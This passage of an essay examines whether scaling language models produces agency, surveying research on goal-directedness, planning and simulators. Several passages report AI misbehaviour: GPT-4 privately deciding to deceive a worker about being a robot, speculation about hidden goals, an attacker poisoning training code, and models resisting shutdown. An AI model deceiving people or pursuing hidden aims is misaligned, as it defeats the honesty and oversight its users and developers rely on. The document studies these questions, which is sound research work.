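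Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, sets a stricter standard, under which talk of wants must capture something that a description of the mechanism would miss. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and "seeking food" captures something these have in common that a physiologist's description would not. A thermostat has one simple mechanism, so talk of wants adds little. Kenton and colleagues also deny that a thermostat is an agent on its own. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it.

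A system can be excellent at planning without having any wider agency. A chess engine, for example, plans extremely well and is clearly goal-directed within a game, but it does nothing between games and would adapt to a change in the rules only if a programmer updated the rules its search uses.

Suppose a language model is writing a story about a burglar. Readers can predict what happens next from the burglar's goals. If the door is locked, he will try the window. Predicting behavior from goals in this way, called the intentional stance, works less well on the model itself, which would write the detective just as readily and will let the burglar fail if the story requires it. Dung thinks the most useful goal to attribute to a large base model as a whole is accurate text prediction. According to the "simulator" view, goals in a model's output generally belong to characters like the burglar.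 The burglar could still do harm if a scaffold carried out his commands on a real computer.

A chatbot asked for a plan to open a café may write an excellent one. This shows knowledge and perhaps planning, but a person has to carry out the plan and deal with whatever goes wrong. Dung holds that the chatbot lacks even minimal autonomy, because it does nothing until someone prompts it. It also lacks what he calls efficacy, the ability to affect the world without going through someone else.

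The same chatbot, run in a loop with tools, can email suppliers, learn that one has closed and look for another, with no change to its parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt. It describes an agentic language model as a model plus a "harness", another word for a scaffold. But the café is still the user's goal, and a new conversation can start without it.

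van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a stricter standard. What an agent does must also reflect what that individual system has experienced and learned over time. They concluded that the language models of the day fell short, but that a suitable architecture around the model, with memory and tools, could potentially be enough. So even this standard doesn't clearly require a different kind of network.

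### Ability and disposition

A system can have the ability to pursue a goal without being disposed to do so. Similarly, a student who could get full marks may hand in the first answer that comes to mind, and someone who sees only the mark can't tell this student from one who tried hard but knew less.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by estimating how well a model would do if it made full use of its abilities. Their measure is

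goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score)

A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor, and a model that acts at random scores 0.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. It may measure each block as often as it likes, but a measurement is typically off by about 10%. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, which shows how accurate it can be. They then simulate the towers that a builder with that accuracy would choose. If towers built from random pairs averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's averaged 17 and the model's averaged 16, the model's goal-directedness would be 0.5, because it improved on random choice by half as much as the simulated builder did.

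Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on this and three other tasks with blocks. Most models failed to make full use of their abilities on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they were still well below what it could have achieved.

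The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about each model. A low score may reflect a competing goal, such as keeping answers short, which developers often train models to do. The eight models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers had to leave out reasoning models because they often invented the results of their own actions. All eight had training beyond pretraining, so the results don't show how a base model would behave.

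Behaviour alone doesn't always show whether a model fails because it lacks ability or because it pursues the goal only weakly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, a text map of a grid with walls and had it move one square at a time toward a goal. Its moves got worse on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

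When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Perhaps the model had learned from games and stories that keys are usually worth having.

Arghal and colleagues trained small programs called probes to read what the model represented from its internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing where the model and the goal were, as well as sequences of planned moves. The model's actions broadly fitted what the probes found. Some of its mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate map of the grid, though someone looking only at its behaviour could take them as a sign that it wasn't pursuing the goal.

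Newer models can also make many sensible moves on a long task and still stop before finishing it. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of items while a separate program checked how many were valid and distinct. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only three of the nine 100-item tasks in each condition.

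It is harder to test whether a model has its own goals, because people supplied the goal in all these experiments. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), five models chose which goals to pursue. People given the same task explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. This is evidence of consistent habits in choosing goals. To show persistent goals, researchers would need to find a model pursuing the same aim across unrelated tasks without being asked.

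### Four readings of "scaling alone"

"Scaling alone" is as ambiguous as "agent". It could refer to any of these:

1. A base model left to itself, which writes whatever documents its training makes likely.
2. A base model that someone prompts, for instance with the first half of an engineer's repair log, so that the likeliest continuation is goal-directed.
3. A base model in a scaffold, which carries out the model's commands and returns the results.
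4. A model with the same architecture that has had further training, such as reinforcement learning.

A person who prompts a model supplies the goal, but the model may still find the sub-goals itself. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives an example from OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4, in which the model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote, in reasoning the worker couldn't see, that it should hide that it was one and invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The testers had given the model access to the website where it found the worker, so the example shows more than prompting.

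A minimal scaffold only passes text back and forth. A more elaborate one might ask the model for a hundred possible actions, have it predict the result of each, and then choose the best. Here the scaffold organises the comparison of actions, so success would show that the model can predict outcomes but not that it plans by itself. Researchers who want to find out what scaling has contributed should use the simplest scaffold that works.

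The amount of further training also varies widely. If a few hundred examples are enough to make a base model work steadily toward goals, pretraining probably supplied most of the ability, but if the further training takes as much compute as pretraining did, it probably supplied much of the ability itself. The two models could have the same architecture, and some people would credit both to scaling.

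Many apparent disagreements come from mixing these readings. Someone who says that language models aren't agents because they only continue text is probably thinking of a base model on its own. Someone who replies that AI can work for hours on a software project is thinking of a model with further training in a scaffold, and both can be right. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny that language models are agents, while van Duijn and colleagues have written a textbook on language-model agents, but both focus on the combination of a model and the software around it.

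Branwen's scaling hypothesis allowed for reinforcement learning, so the success of models trained that way fits his view but doesn't show that text prediction is enough. Byrnes disagrees with scaling optimists on all four readings, because a better prompt or scaffold wouldn't supply the learning method he thinks is missing.

The readings also differ in how much warning there would be before a model becomes an agent. People can write a prompt in minutes and a simple scaffold in days. If a model needs only these to act as an agent, it could become one after its developer has tested and released it. Large-scale further training takes longer, and the developer can measure the model's progress along the way.

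## How learning to predict text could produce goal-directed behaviour

A reader of an online forum accepted that a larger language model might surpass people at many tasks, but asked why it would start trying to achieve things in the world when its training taught it only to output likely text. Paul Christiano replied with five ways this could happen. In four, a person supplies the goal through a prompt, a reward or a piece of software. In the other, goal-directed thinking develops inside the model because it helps the model predict text.

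### Christiano's five routes

The simplest route is imitation. Someone gives the model the start of a text in which a person is pursuing a goal, and the model predicts what that person does next. If the text is a buyer's correspondence about a late delivery, the next email is likely to ask for a new date, and if the supplier is evasive, the one after that is likely to threaten to cancel. The model is still predicting text, but once software sends the emails, they steer events toward an outcome. Christiano thought this was probably the most common use of the largest models at the time. Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, mentions SayCan, which used a language model to turn "I spilled something; can you help?" into steps for a robot, such as finding a sponge and bringing it to the user.

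A model that imitates people copies their failures along with their skills. If it continues a story about an ambitious villain, it may have him overlook something and lose, because such stories often end that way. Developers also don't always know whom a model has learned to imitate. Christiano describes how an attacker could publish code that contains traces of real attacks, so that a model trained on it might later reproduce them.

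A model can also work backwards from a result. The prompt states an outcome and leaves a gap for the action that led to it, for example "The shop sold out today, because this morning the manager". Suppose the training data describe 1,000 days at this shop. The manager emailed customers on 100 of them, and the shop sold out on 60 of those. It also sold out on 90 of the 900 days without an email. A model that has learned these frequencies gives a 10% chance that the manager sent an email on an ordinary day, but a 40% chance (60 out of 150) on a day when the shop sold out. Stating the result makes the model four times as likely to predict the action that helps bring it about, though nobody trained the model to sell anything.

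Decision Transformers use this idea deliberately. Researchers train a network on records of play, each labelled with the score that followed, and then have it predict actions that precede a high score. According to Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, such a network can match the best methods for learning from recorded play even when the recorded moves were random. The approach is less reliable when an action tends to precede a result without causing it. If the manager sends emails mainly before public holidays, the holidays rather than the emails may be emptying the shelves.

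Reinforcement learning is more direct, because it rewards whole courses of action that succeed. Christiano thinks it might keep a language model imitating the kind of person who would earn a high reward, or redirect the model's planning from prediction to earning the reward. It could also build goal-directed behaviour from scratch, which would presumably take much more training. A Decision Transformer learns what precedes both low and high scores and lets the user choose which score to aim for, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters so that the model aims for high scores.

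Finally, an elaborate scaffold can choose actions using the model's predictions. A scaffold that manages a warehouse might ask the model for 50 proposals for reducing late deliveries, ask it to predict the result of each, and carry out the one that scores best. The goal is in the scoring rule, so the model would make the same predictions for a program with the opposite goal. But choosing the best of many predictions favours proposals the model has overrated. If all 50 are equally good, the scaffold will pick whichever one the model has overrated most.

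The table shows which routes require only scaling under each of the four readings of "scaling alone", assuming that each reading also allows everything the readings to its left allow.

| Route | Base model left to itself | With a prompt | With a scaffold | With further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating an agent | Only when a document happens to feature one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Working back from a stated result | Only by chance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
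| Planning learned because it improves prediction | Yes, if it happens at all | Yes, if it happens at all | Yes, if it happens at all | Yes, if it happens at all |
| Outer loop that picks actions | No | No | Yes, if an elaborate scaffold counts | Yes, if an elaborate scaffold counts |
| Reinforcement learning | No | No | No | Yes |

Christiano called the learned-planning route significantly more speculative than reinforcement learning, an outer loop or working back from results, and said that nobody had yet seen worrying examples of it. It still matters most to the question of spontaneous agency, because it is the only route that doesn't depend on a reward, a program or a prompt.

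### Does better prediction require planning?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Much text is about people who are pursuing plans, so a model that represents their plans predicts the text better.
2. A predictor has to choose what to compute and what to keep track of, and it can make some of these choices better by considering their consequences.
3. Training favours whatever predicts better, so at a large enough scale it will produce this kind of planning.
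4. A planning process that training created for prediction may pursue something else in new circumstances.

Branwen's argument that shortcuts stop working at scale supports the premise about people's plans. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the example of a dozen people at dinner who scheme for power as they talk. A reader who has worked out who is plotting against whom can guess the next remark better than one who knows only how dinner conversations usually go.

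However, this understanding lowers the average loss only slightly. Suppose that in a text of 10,000 tokens, five depend on working out a character's plan, and that understanding the plan raises the probability of the right token from 0.2 to 0.8. The loss on each of the five falls by ln 4, about 1.39, but the average loss over the whole text falls by only 0.0007. Branwen once doubted that models would ever learn such deep patterns. He thought it might take more text than exists, or that models might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 largely removed his doubts, though its successes were on short tasks.

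Representing a plan is also different from having one. A chess commentator may predict a player's next move by working out what attack she is preparing, without caring who wins. But the commentator has to do much of the player's thinking. Training on text about planners is therefore a good reason to expect larger models to be able to plan, but a much weaker reason to expect them to be inclined to.

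Christiano's own argument rests on the premise about what to compute, which concerns how the model works rather than the people it reads about. A language model does a limited amount of computation on each token, so it can't follow up every clue in a long detective novel. Training adjusts how the model processes early tokens partly according to how much this helps with later ones, so training favours working out in chapter two what will matter in chapter thirty. The model might do this with a fixed habit, such as keeping track of everyone who was near the body. Christiano expects that a sufficiently powerful model could do better by comparing its options, for instance by predicting that the train times will matter more than the terms of the will.

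Habits may be enough, though. Training tunes them on an enormous amount of text, and following a habit takes less computation than weighing alternatives. A model can also look back at an earlier passage once it turns out to matter. Even if planning of this kind did develop inside a predictor, it would have very few options, because it would consider only what to compute next, much as a chess engine considers only legal moves.

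The premise about training is only partly true, because training doesn't find everything that would lower the loss. In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, the pessimist imagines training data that list pieces of text next to their SHA-256 hashes, which are codes that are easy to compute from the text but practically impossible to reverse. A model that could reverse them would have a lower loss. The optimist agrees, but points out that deep learning isn't cracking hashes. Training changes the parameters in small steps and favours those that help immediately, and part of a method for reversing hashes is no help until the rest is in place. Partial planning ability may be more useful, since even looking one step ahead could help. Christiano admits that a concrete version of his story would have to describe the planning machinery inside a network and how training produces it. He thinks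 people can do this only well enough to show that it is possible in principle.

### What the training signal leaves out

The step from planning about prediction to acting in the world is the weakest part of the argument. In pretraining, the text is fixed in advance, so the model's output never changes its later input. Suppose the author wrote that she made a cup of tea, and the model gives "tea" a probability of only 0.01. The model gets a high loss on that token, but it still predicts the next token from a text that contains "tea". A model that could steer a text toward easier topics would therefore not lower its loss by trying to do so during pretraining.

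Conjecture uses this fact to argue against the idea that a language model is an agent that values accurate prediction. Such an agent should try to make text more predictable, improve itself and prevent anyone from shutting it down. Pretraining rewards none of this, and janus would be very surprised to see a GPT model behave this way.

Pretraining doesn't reward goals about the world, but they could still arise because it doesn't penalise them either. A model with a hidden aim has the same loss as a model without one if it predicts equally well. Christiano worries about a model that pursues some other goal and keeps predicting well because doing so serves that goal. The pessimist in Davis's dialogue adds that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet they came to want food and sex for their own sake and invented contraception. Selection can therefore produce goals that differ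 from what it selects for. But evolution selected animals for what they did in the world, and a model in pretraining has never done anything in the world, so goals about the world are a less likely by-product of pretraining.

A reader commenting on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* suggests one conceivable exception, in which a model might find a flaw in the computer it runs on and read the correct answer directly. Training would reward this with a perfect score. But the attempt would not improve the model's score until it could break into the computer, so it is hard to see how training could build the ability gradually.

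Larger base models therefore seem fairly likely to learn some planning, but unlikely to develop lasting goals of their own from prediction alone. Experiments on base models can test the claim about planning.

### Simulators and the agents they portray

A model may be able to plan for the people in its output without having their goals, so it helps to have separate words for the model and those people. Conjecture calls the model a simulator and the people and things it portrays simulacra. A simulator relates to its simulacra much as the laws of physics relate to the things that obey them. The laws of physics govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but if the student fails, we attribute the failure to the student, because another student who obeys the same laws may pass.

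The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model trained to predict can portray agents with any goals and any level of skill up to the model's own. Better prediction doesn't automatically make the portrayed agents more effective, since much of what people write is tired, mistaken or careless. For example, a model that perfectly predicted a weak chess player's moves would play weak chess.

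This makes forecasting harder. A base model that does badly on a test of planning may be imitating a character who plans badly, and the same model might do much better with another prompt. One failed test therefore doesn't show that a model is unable to plan, although one success can show that it is able to.

The usual reply to the simulator view is that an agent portrayed by a model still acts. Conjecture itself cites the writer Veedrac, who argues that a model can, in effect, act as an agent that kills you without caring about the consequences of its actions. The optimist in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* says that "a simulation of an agent is an agent". This seems right for anyone affected by the agent's actions, as with the fictional burglar whose commands a scaffold carries out.

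But the simulator view suggests that such an agent might fail because the model can stop portraying it when the scene changes. On a long project, the text has to keep prompting the model to portray the same determined worker. If each page had a 0.1% chance of ending that portrayal, the worker would last 100 pages about 90% of the time, but 5,000 pages less than 1% of the time. A scaffold can help by restating the role and the goal at every step, and further training can make one character the model's default.

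Both of these go beyond the models janus describes. The strict version of the view covers only models trained to predict, and the essay leaves open how far reinforcement learning moves a model away from being a simulator. The view describes base models well, but it is less clear how well it describes the AI products of 2026.

### The alien actress

In Davis's dialogue, the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia disagree about whether a language model might contain an agent other than the ones it portrays. Doomimir compares the model to a captured alien whom people force to act in a play. She can learn her lines perfectly, but her character's obedience in the script is no evidence of whether she will rebel after the show. Simplicia replies that the alien had goals before she learned the part, whereas a neural network had none before training, which only fits it to data.

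Simplicia cites a small network trained to add numbers modulo 59, keeping only the remainder after division by 59. Researchers trained it on 80% of the possible sums, and it learned a method that also worked for the rest, though countless other functions fit the same examples. She takes this as a sign that training tends to find the intended rule. Modular addition is a favourable case for her view because it has a short, exact rule. In Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment, some models learned the wrong rule.

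A reader of *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* thought even Simplicia had conceded too much. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each more capable than the last, but the reader saw no matching trend toward an inner agent, and the loss function doesn't require one. The extra intelligence seemed to go directly into prediction. This is reasonable evidence, since an inner agent that grew with scale would probably have been clumsy at first, and people might have noticed it. But observers mostly judged the models by what they wrote, which would show little sign of an agent whose aims rarely conflicted with good prediction. Someone else pointed to research in which networks of the same type learned to run optimisation procedures internally. Such networks can therefore learn to search for good solutions, but the solutions needn't concern anything outside the network.

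Another reader answered with a puzzle in which a prompt gives the hash of a password that the prompt's author has just made up, and the model has to continue with the password. A person could run a search program or pay the author $5 to reveal it. A language model on its own can do neither, so the reader concluded that agency is part of ordinary human intelligence and that prediction alone will never reach the human level. The original commenter objected that the model must guess immediately, with no chance to act first.

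A bare model's failure here is therefore weak evidence about what it has learned. But some tasks can be done only by acting, so developers have a strong reason to put the model in a scaffold.

Readers also disagreed about what a portrayed agent's words show. In Davis's example, GPT-4 plays an assistant that agrees to let its user shut it down. One reader objected that agreeing in a conversation isn't an action, because a real user would just stop the program. Another said a better test would be to give the model a command described as deleting it permanently, tell it to shut itself down, and see whether it runs the command.

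### The cost of waiting for feedback

Even if training can produce a long-term planner, it may take too much compute. Someone learning to balance a pole on one hand finds out within a second whether a movement helped, while someone learning to run a company may wait years to find out whether a decision did. Cotra's 2020 forecast accounts for this difference with the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* defines as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to an AI system makes it better or worse. This differs from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a finished model can complete.

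Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates the compute for a training run as

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, H is the effective horizon in seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs. Compute rises in proportion to H, so going from a horizon of one second to one of an hour multiplies it by 3,600. To see why, imagine adding a blank screen after every frame of a video game. The blank screens teach a network nothing, so it has to process twice as many frames to learn the same amount.

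Cotra applies the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a horizon of one hour, 10^11 operations per second and about three billion parameters. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion data points. Training takes about 2 × 10^25 operations, which she priced at $200 million. With a horizon of one second, training would cost about $60,000.

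Cotra's median estimates for transformative AI ran from 10^31 operations, if horizons of seconds or minutes are enough, to 10^38, if they have to be around a year. If effective compute grows threefold a year, that gap is nearly 15 years of progress. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon is that a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability in people, and selecting the better learner of two similar animals may have taken a whole generation.

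### Whether text avoids the cost

Pretraining has about the shortest horizon possible, because the model gets a score on every token. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so it got about 300 billion scores. If it had received only one score for each passage of 2,048 tokens, the longest it could process at once, it would have got about 150 million from the same text.

Text can also convey in a few lines feedback that took its writers years to get. A company history may describe a decision in one paragraph and the resulting bankruptcy in the next. An engineer's repair log reflects habits she learned from years of failed repairs, and a model that learns to imitate the log picks up some of those habits without needing years of feedback itself. Cotra lists imitating experts as one way to get long-term judgement from short-horizon training. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher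 at Epoch AI, likewise argues that developers can do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on long ones, so applying the formula directly to a long task overestimates the compute needed. The researcher held this conclusion tentatively, and found horizon lengths too hard to measure for the formula to be very useful in forecasting.

Training on text doesn't eliminate all the compute needed for learning over long horizons, however. Next-token training scores a model's plan by how well it matches what the author wrote, whether or not the plan worked. Writers leave out much of what they tried and rejected, and nobody has written about situations that haven't arisen yet. A model may therefore still need some training in which it acts and waits for the result, and even a small amount could account for most of the compute. If 1% of the data has a horizon of a year, the average horizon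 is at least 3.7 days, and training takes over 300,000 times as much compute as it would with a horizon of one second.

Cotra also tried a mixture in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on, from one second up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes with a share of 80% and 4.4 years with a share of 20%. The right share depends on how well skills learned on short tasks transfer to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 is an encouraging example. By Cotra's account, games typically lasted about 20 minutes, but a horizon of about two minutes was enough for strong play, because the program's excellent fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

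In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave the possibility that short-horizon training would be enough as one reason she had come to expect transformative AI sooner. Later progress on software is consistent with this, though it may not extend to other work. A commenter on Redwood Research's assessment of AI in software engineering argues that AIs succeed at the longest tasks mainly because those tasks are easy to split up and delegate. If so, a model can finish a very long project without having learned from feedback on that timescale, but only when the project divides into short pieces.

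When a task can't be split into shorter ones, the cost of training depends on how many long examples a pretrained model needs. Ten thousand attempts at a ten-hour task add up to about 11 years of experience, under half a percent of the 3,000 years that Cotra estimates a person would need to read GPT-3's training text. Ten million attempts would add up to more than 11,000 years. If thousands are enough, a developer could add long-term planning to an existing model quickly and cheaply. If it takes millions, the ability will probably improve over several years, at growing expense.

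## How far models trained only on text can plan

The claim that predicting text is enough to produce planning is about base models, but many of the best-known planning experiments used models with further training. When such a model succeeds, its ability to plan may have come from pretraining or from the later training. When it fails, pretraining probably didn't give it a reliable ability to plan, though chat training could have hidden that ability.

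### Preparing for later tokens

A language model computes a long list of numbers for each token in a text, and it can use these lists when it predicts later tokens. The lists often contain information about words that are still several tokens away. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, consider two explanations. The first, which they call pre-caching, is that the model computes something early because it will help predict a later token, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. The second, which they call breadcrumbs, is that the information most useful for predicting the next token also happens to help with later ones.

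Ordinary training encourages pre-caching because it adjusts early computations partly to improve predictions of later tokens. Wu and colleagues prevented this with "myopic" training, in which a model can still use its earlier computations, but training adjusts each one only to improve the prediction at its own position. If an ordinary model does much better than a myopic one, pre-caching must be helping it.

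The first test used an artificial task that rewards preparation. A small model reads a series of random numbers and usually has to output the current one. Occasionally it has to take a sine function of each of the previous ten numbers and output the sum. Ten sines are hard to compute at once, so the model does better if it computes each one when its number arrives. The ordinary model learned to do this even when the sum came up only 1% of the time, so that any given sine had less than a 10% chance of being needed. Its loss was 0.096, while the myopic model's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

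On real text the difference was much smaller. A 124-million-parameter network with GPT-2's design reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. Most of the apparent preparation in a model this small therefore consists of breadcrumbs, which are features computed to predict the next token that also help with later ones.

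The gap grew with model size in Pythia, a family of open models that the researchers tested at up to 2.8 billion parameters. They continued training existing Pythia models instead of starting from scratch, so the myopic versions began with whatever tendency to prepare ahead ordinary training had produced. This makes the size of the gap hard to interpret, but its direction supports Christiano's premise that training favours working out early what will matter later.

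These were all base models, so the result applies directly to pretraining. But the training sequences were only 64 tokens long (two or three sentences), so the result can't show whether a larger model writing chapter two of a book prepares for chapter thirty.

How far ahead a model looks also seems to depend on what its training task requires. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed models' internal activity into short codes and measured how much these revealed about later tokens. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the codes mostly held information about the next few tokens. On long path-finding problems, where the right first step depends on the destination, they held information about much later tokens, even in models trained only to predict the next token.

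### Choosing the rhyme first

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how the company's chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. The model could choose the rhyming word first and write toward it, or start the line without having chosen one. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular word or sound. They used the copy to trace which features led to each word of the output, then checked the trace by changing the same features in the original model.

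Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of its own line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model tended to write a line ending in "habit" instead. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", three words before "rabbit", which set up the comparison.

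The researchers also added features for unrelated words in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases, and usually wrote a sensible sentence leading up to it. In the carrot poem, adding the feature for "green" changed the ending only at the line break.

This is good evidence that the model can choose a target and write toward it, but it doesn't show how often the model does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either their tools missed the planning in the other poems or the model sometimes improvises. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained further after pretraining, so the study can't show whether the planning came from pretraining.

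Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested rhyme planning in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, including base versions of all but the largest. For example, they took each model's average internal activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted its average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then added the difference to the model's activity as it processed a new line ending in the "sick" sound. Most models produced a "pain" rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly.

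The switch alone doesn't prove that the models were planning, because a model that chose its rhyme only at the last word would also use the information at the end of the first line, which the researchers had changed. The words in the middle of the line are better evidence. After a line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it toward words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which differs from the third word on.

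In another test, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model filled in a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even with the first line gone, so the rest of the second line must have been leading up to that sound. When the models answered questions, the coming answer also affected the words before it. Steering a model from an answer like "eye" to one like "heart" made it write "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun.

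Base models showed all of this, though generally more weakly than the chat versions, and small models showed it more weakly than large ones. Pretraining therefore seems to produce some look-ahead, and further training strengthens it. Even the smallest models, with a billion parameters, had some look-ahead, so it didn't appear suddenly in larger ones. But it covers only a line of verse or a short answer, and its target is a single word or sound.

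### Moving blocks

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. Blocksworld is a standard test of planning. Coloured blocks sit on a table or on top of one another, and the solver has to rearrange them by moving one block at a time. Only blocks with nothing on top of them can be moved. A program can check whether each plan works.

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave these puzzles to two base models, GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM, each with about 175 billion parameters. Each prompt contained the rules, a solved example and a new puzzle with at most five blocks. GPT-3 solved 1% and BLOOM 1.6%. A version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions solved 6.8%. Of 50 people given one puzzle each, 39 (78%) solved it.

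The base models did better when they could copy the example's plan. GPT-3 gave a correct plan 77% of the time when the new puzzle differed from the example only in the order of the goal's parts, but failed all 600 times when the new puzzle needed just the first few steps of the example's plan. Most of the instruction-trained model's failed plans were not close to correct. A conventional planning program changed the model's plans by about seven steps on average to reach working plans of about 12 steps, though it did not search for the smallest repair.

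The same research group turned its puzzles into a public benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), and kept testing new models on it. One set of puzzles disguises Blocksworld by giving its objects and actions misleading names. The underlying problem is unchanged, so a conventional planner finds it no harder. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report how much the new names affected language models. This table combines their results with those from 2023, using each model's better score where they tried two kinds of prompt:

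| Model | Training | Ordinary names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Pretraining only | 1% | – |
| BLOOM | Pretraining only | 1.6% | – |
| GPT-4 | Chat | 35% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Chat | 63% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 98% | 53% |

The chat models had apparently learned a good deal about stacking blocks but couldn't apply it to a reworded version of the same problem. People would probably find the disguised puzzles harder too, but GPT-4 solved only 10% of them even when the prompt explained how to translate the new names back into the old ones. This suggests that the chat models depended heavily on familiar wording and had no general method for searching through possible moves.

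By 2026, these puzzles were too easy for the leading models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without help from a planning program, solved an average of 97% of problems across four PlanBench sets, including disguised Blocksworld.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used 360 new and much harder tasks of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without any tools, and the best conventional planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231. In its written reasoning, it often recognised four of the eight kinds of task despite the random names, including Blocksworld. But it solved only seven fewer tasks in total on the four kinds it didn't recognise, so remembering known puzzles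 can't explain most of its success.

These results refute the general claim that language models can't plan, but the models that did well had all received reasoning training. GPT-4.1, a chat model without it, solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with random ones. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose first version came out three months before GPT-4.1, solved 157 and 93. Much of the apparent jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, which solved 205 and 152, is therefore due to reasoning training rather than a few months of progress.

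### The open-ended loops of 2023

A Blocksworld puzzle specifies the goal and every permitted move. In the spring of 2023, two open-source programs, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, gave chat models such as GPT-4 much vaguer goals, such as researching a market or starting a business. The program prompted the model to divide the goal into tasks and carry out the first one, then gave it the result and prompted it for the next step. This loop could continue indefinitely without a person choosing any of the steps.

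The programs attracted great interest but rarely finished anything substantial. Users reported that they repeated the same web searches, kept adding new subtasks, lost track of what they had done and drifted away from the original goal. Most of this evidence is anecdotal, and the software was crude, but the basic loop is much the same as in the harnesses that van Duijn and colleagues describe. So the idea of a loop was sound, and the programs failed largely because the models had short memories and carried out steps unreliably.

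The models could usually write a reasonable list of tasks at the start. The failures came later, so the models may have been worse at carrying out plans than at making them.

### Carrying out a supplied plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated planning from execution by giving models the plan. The prompt contained a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time.

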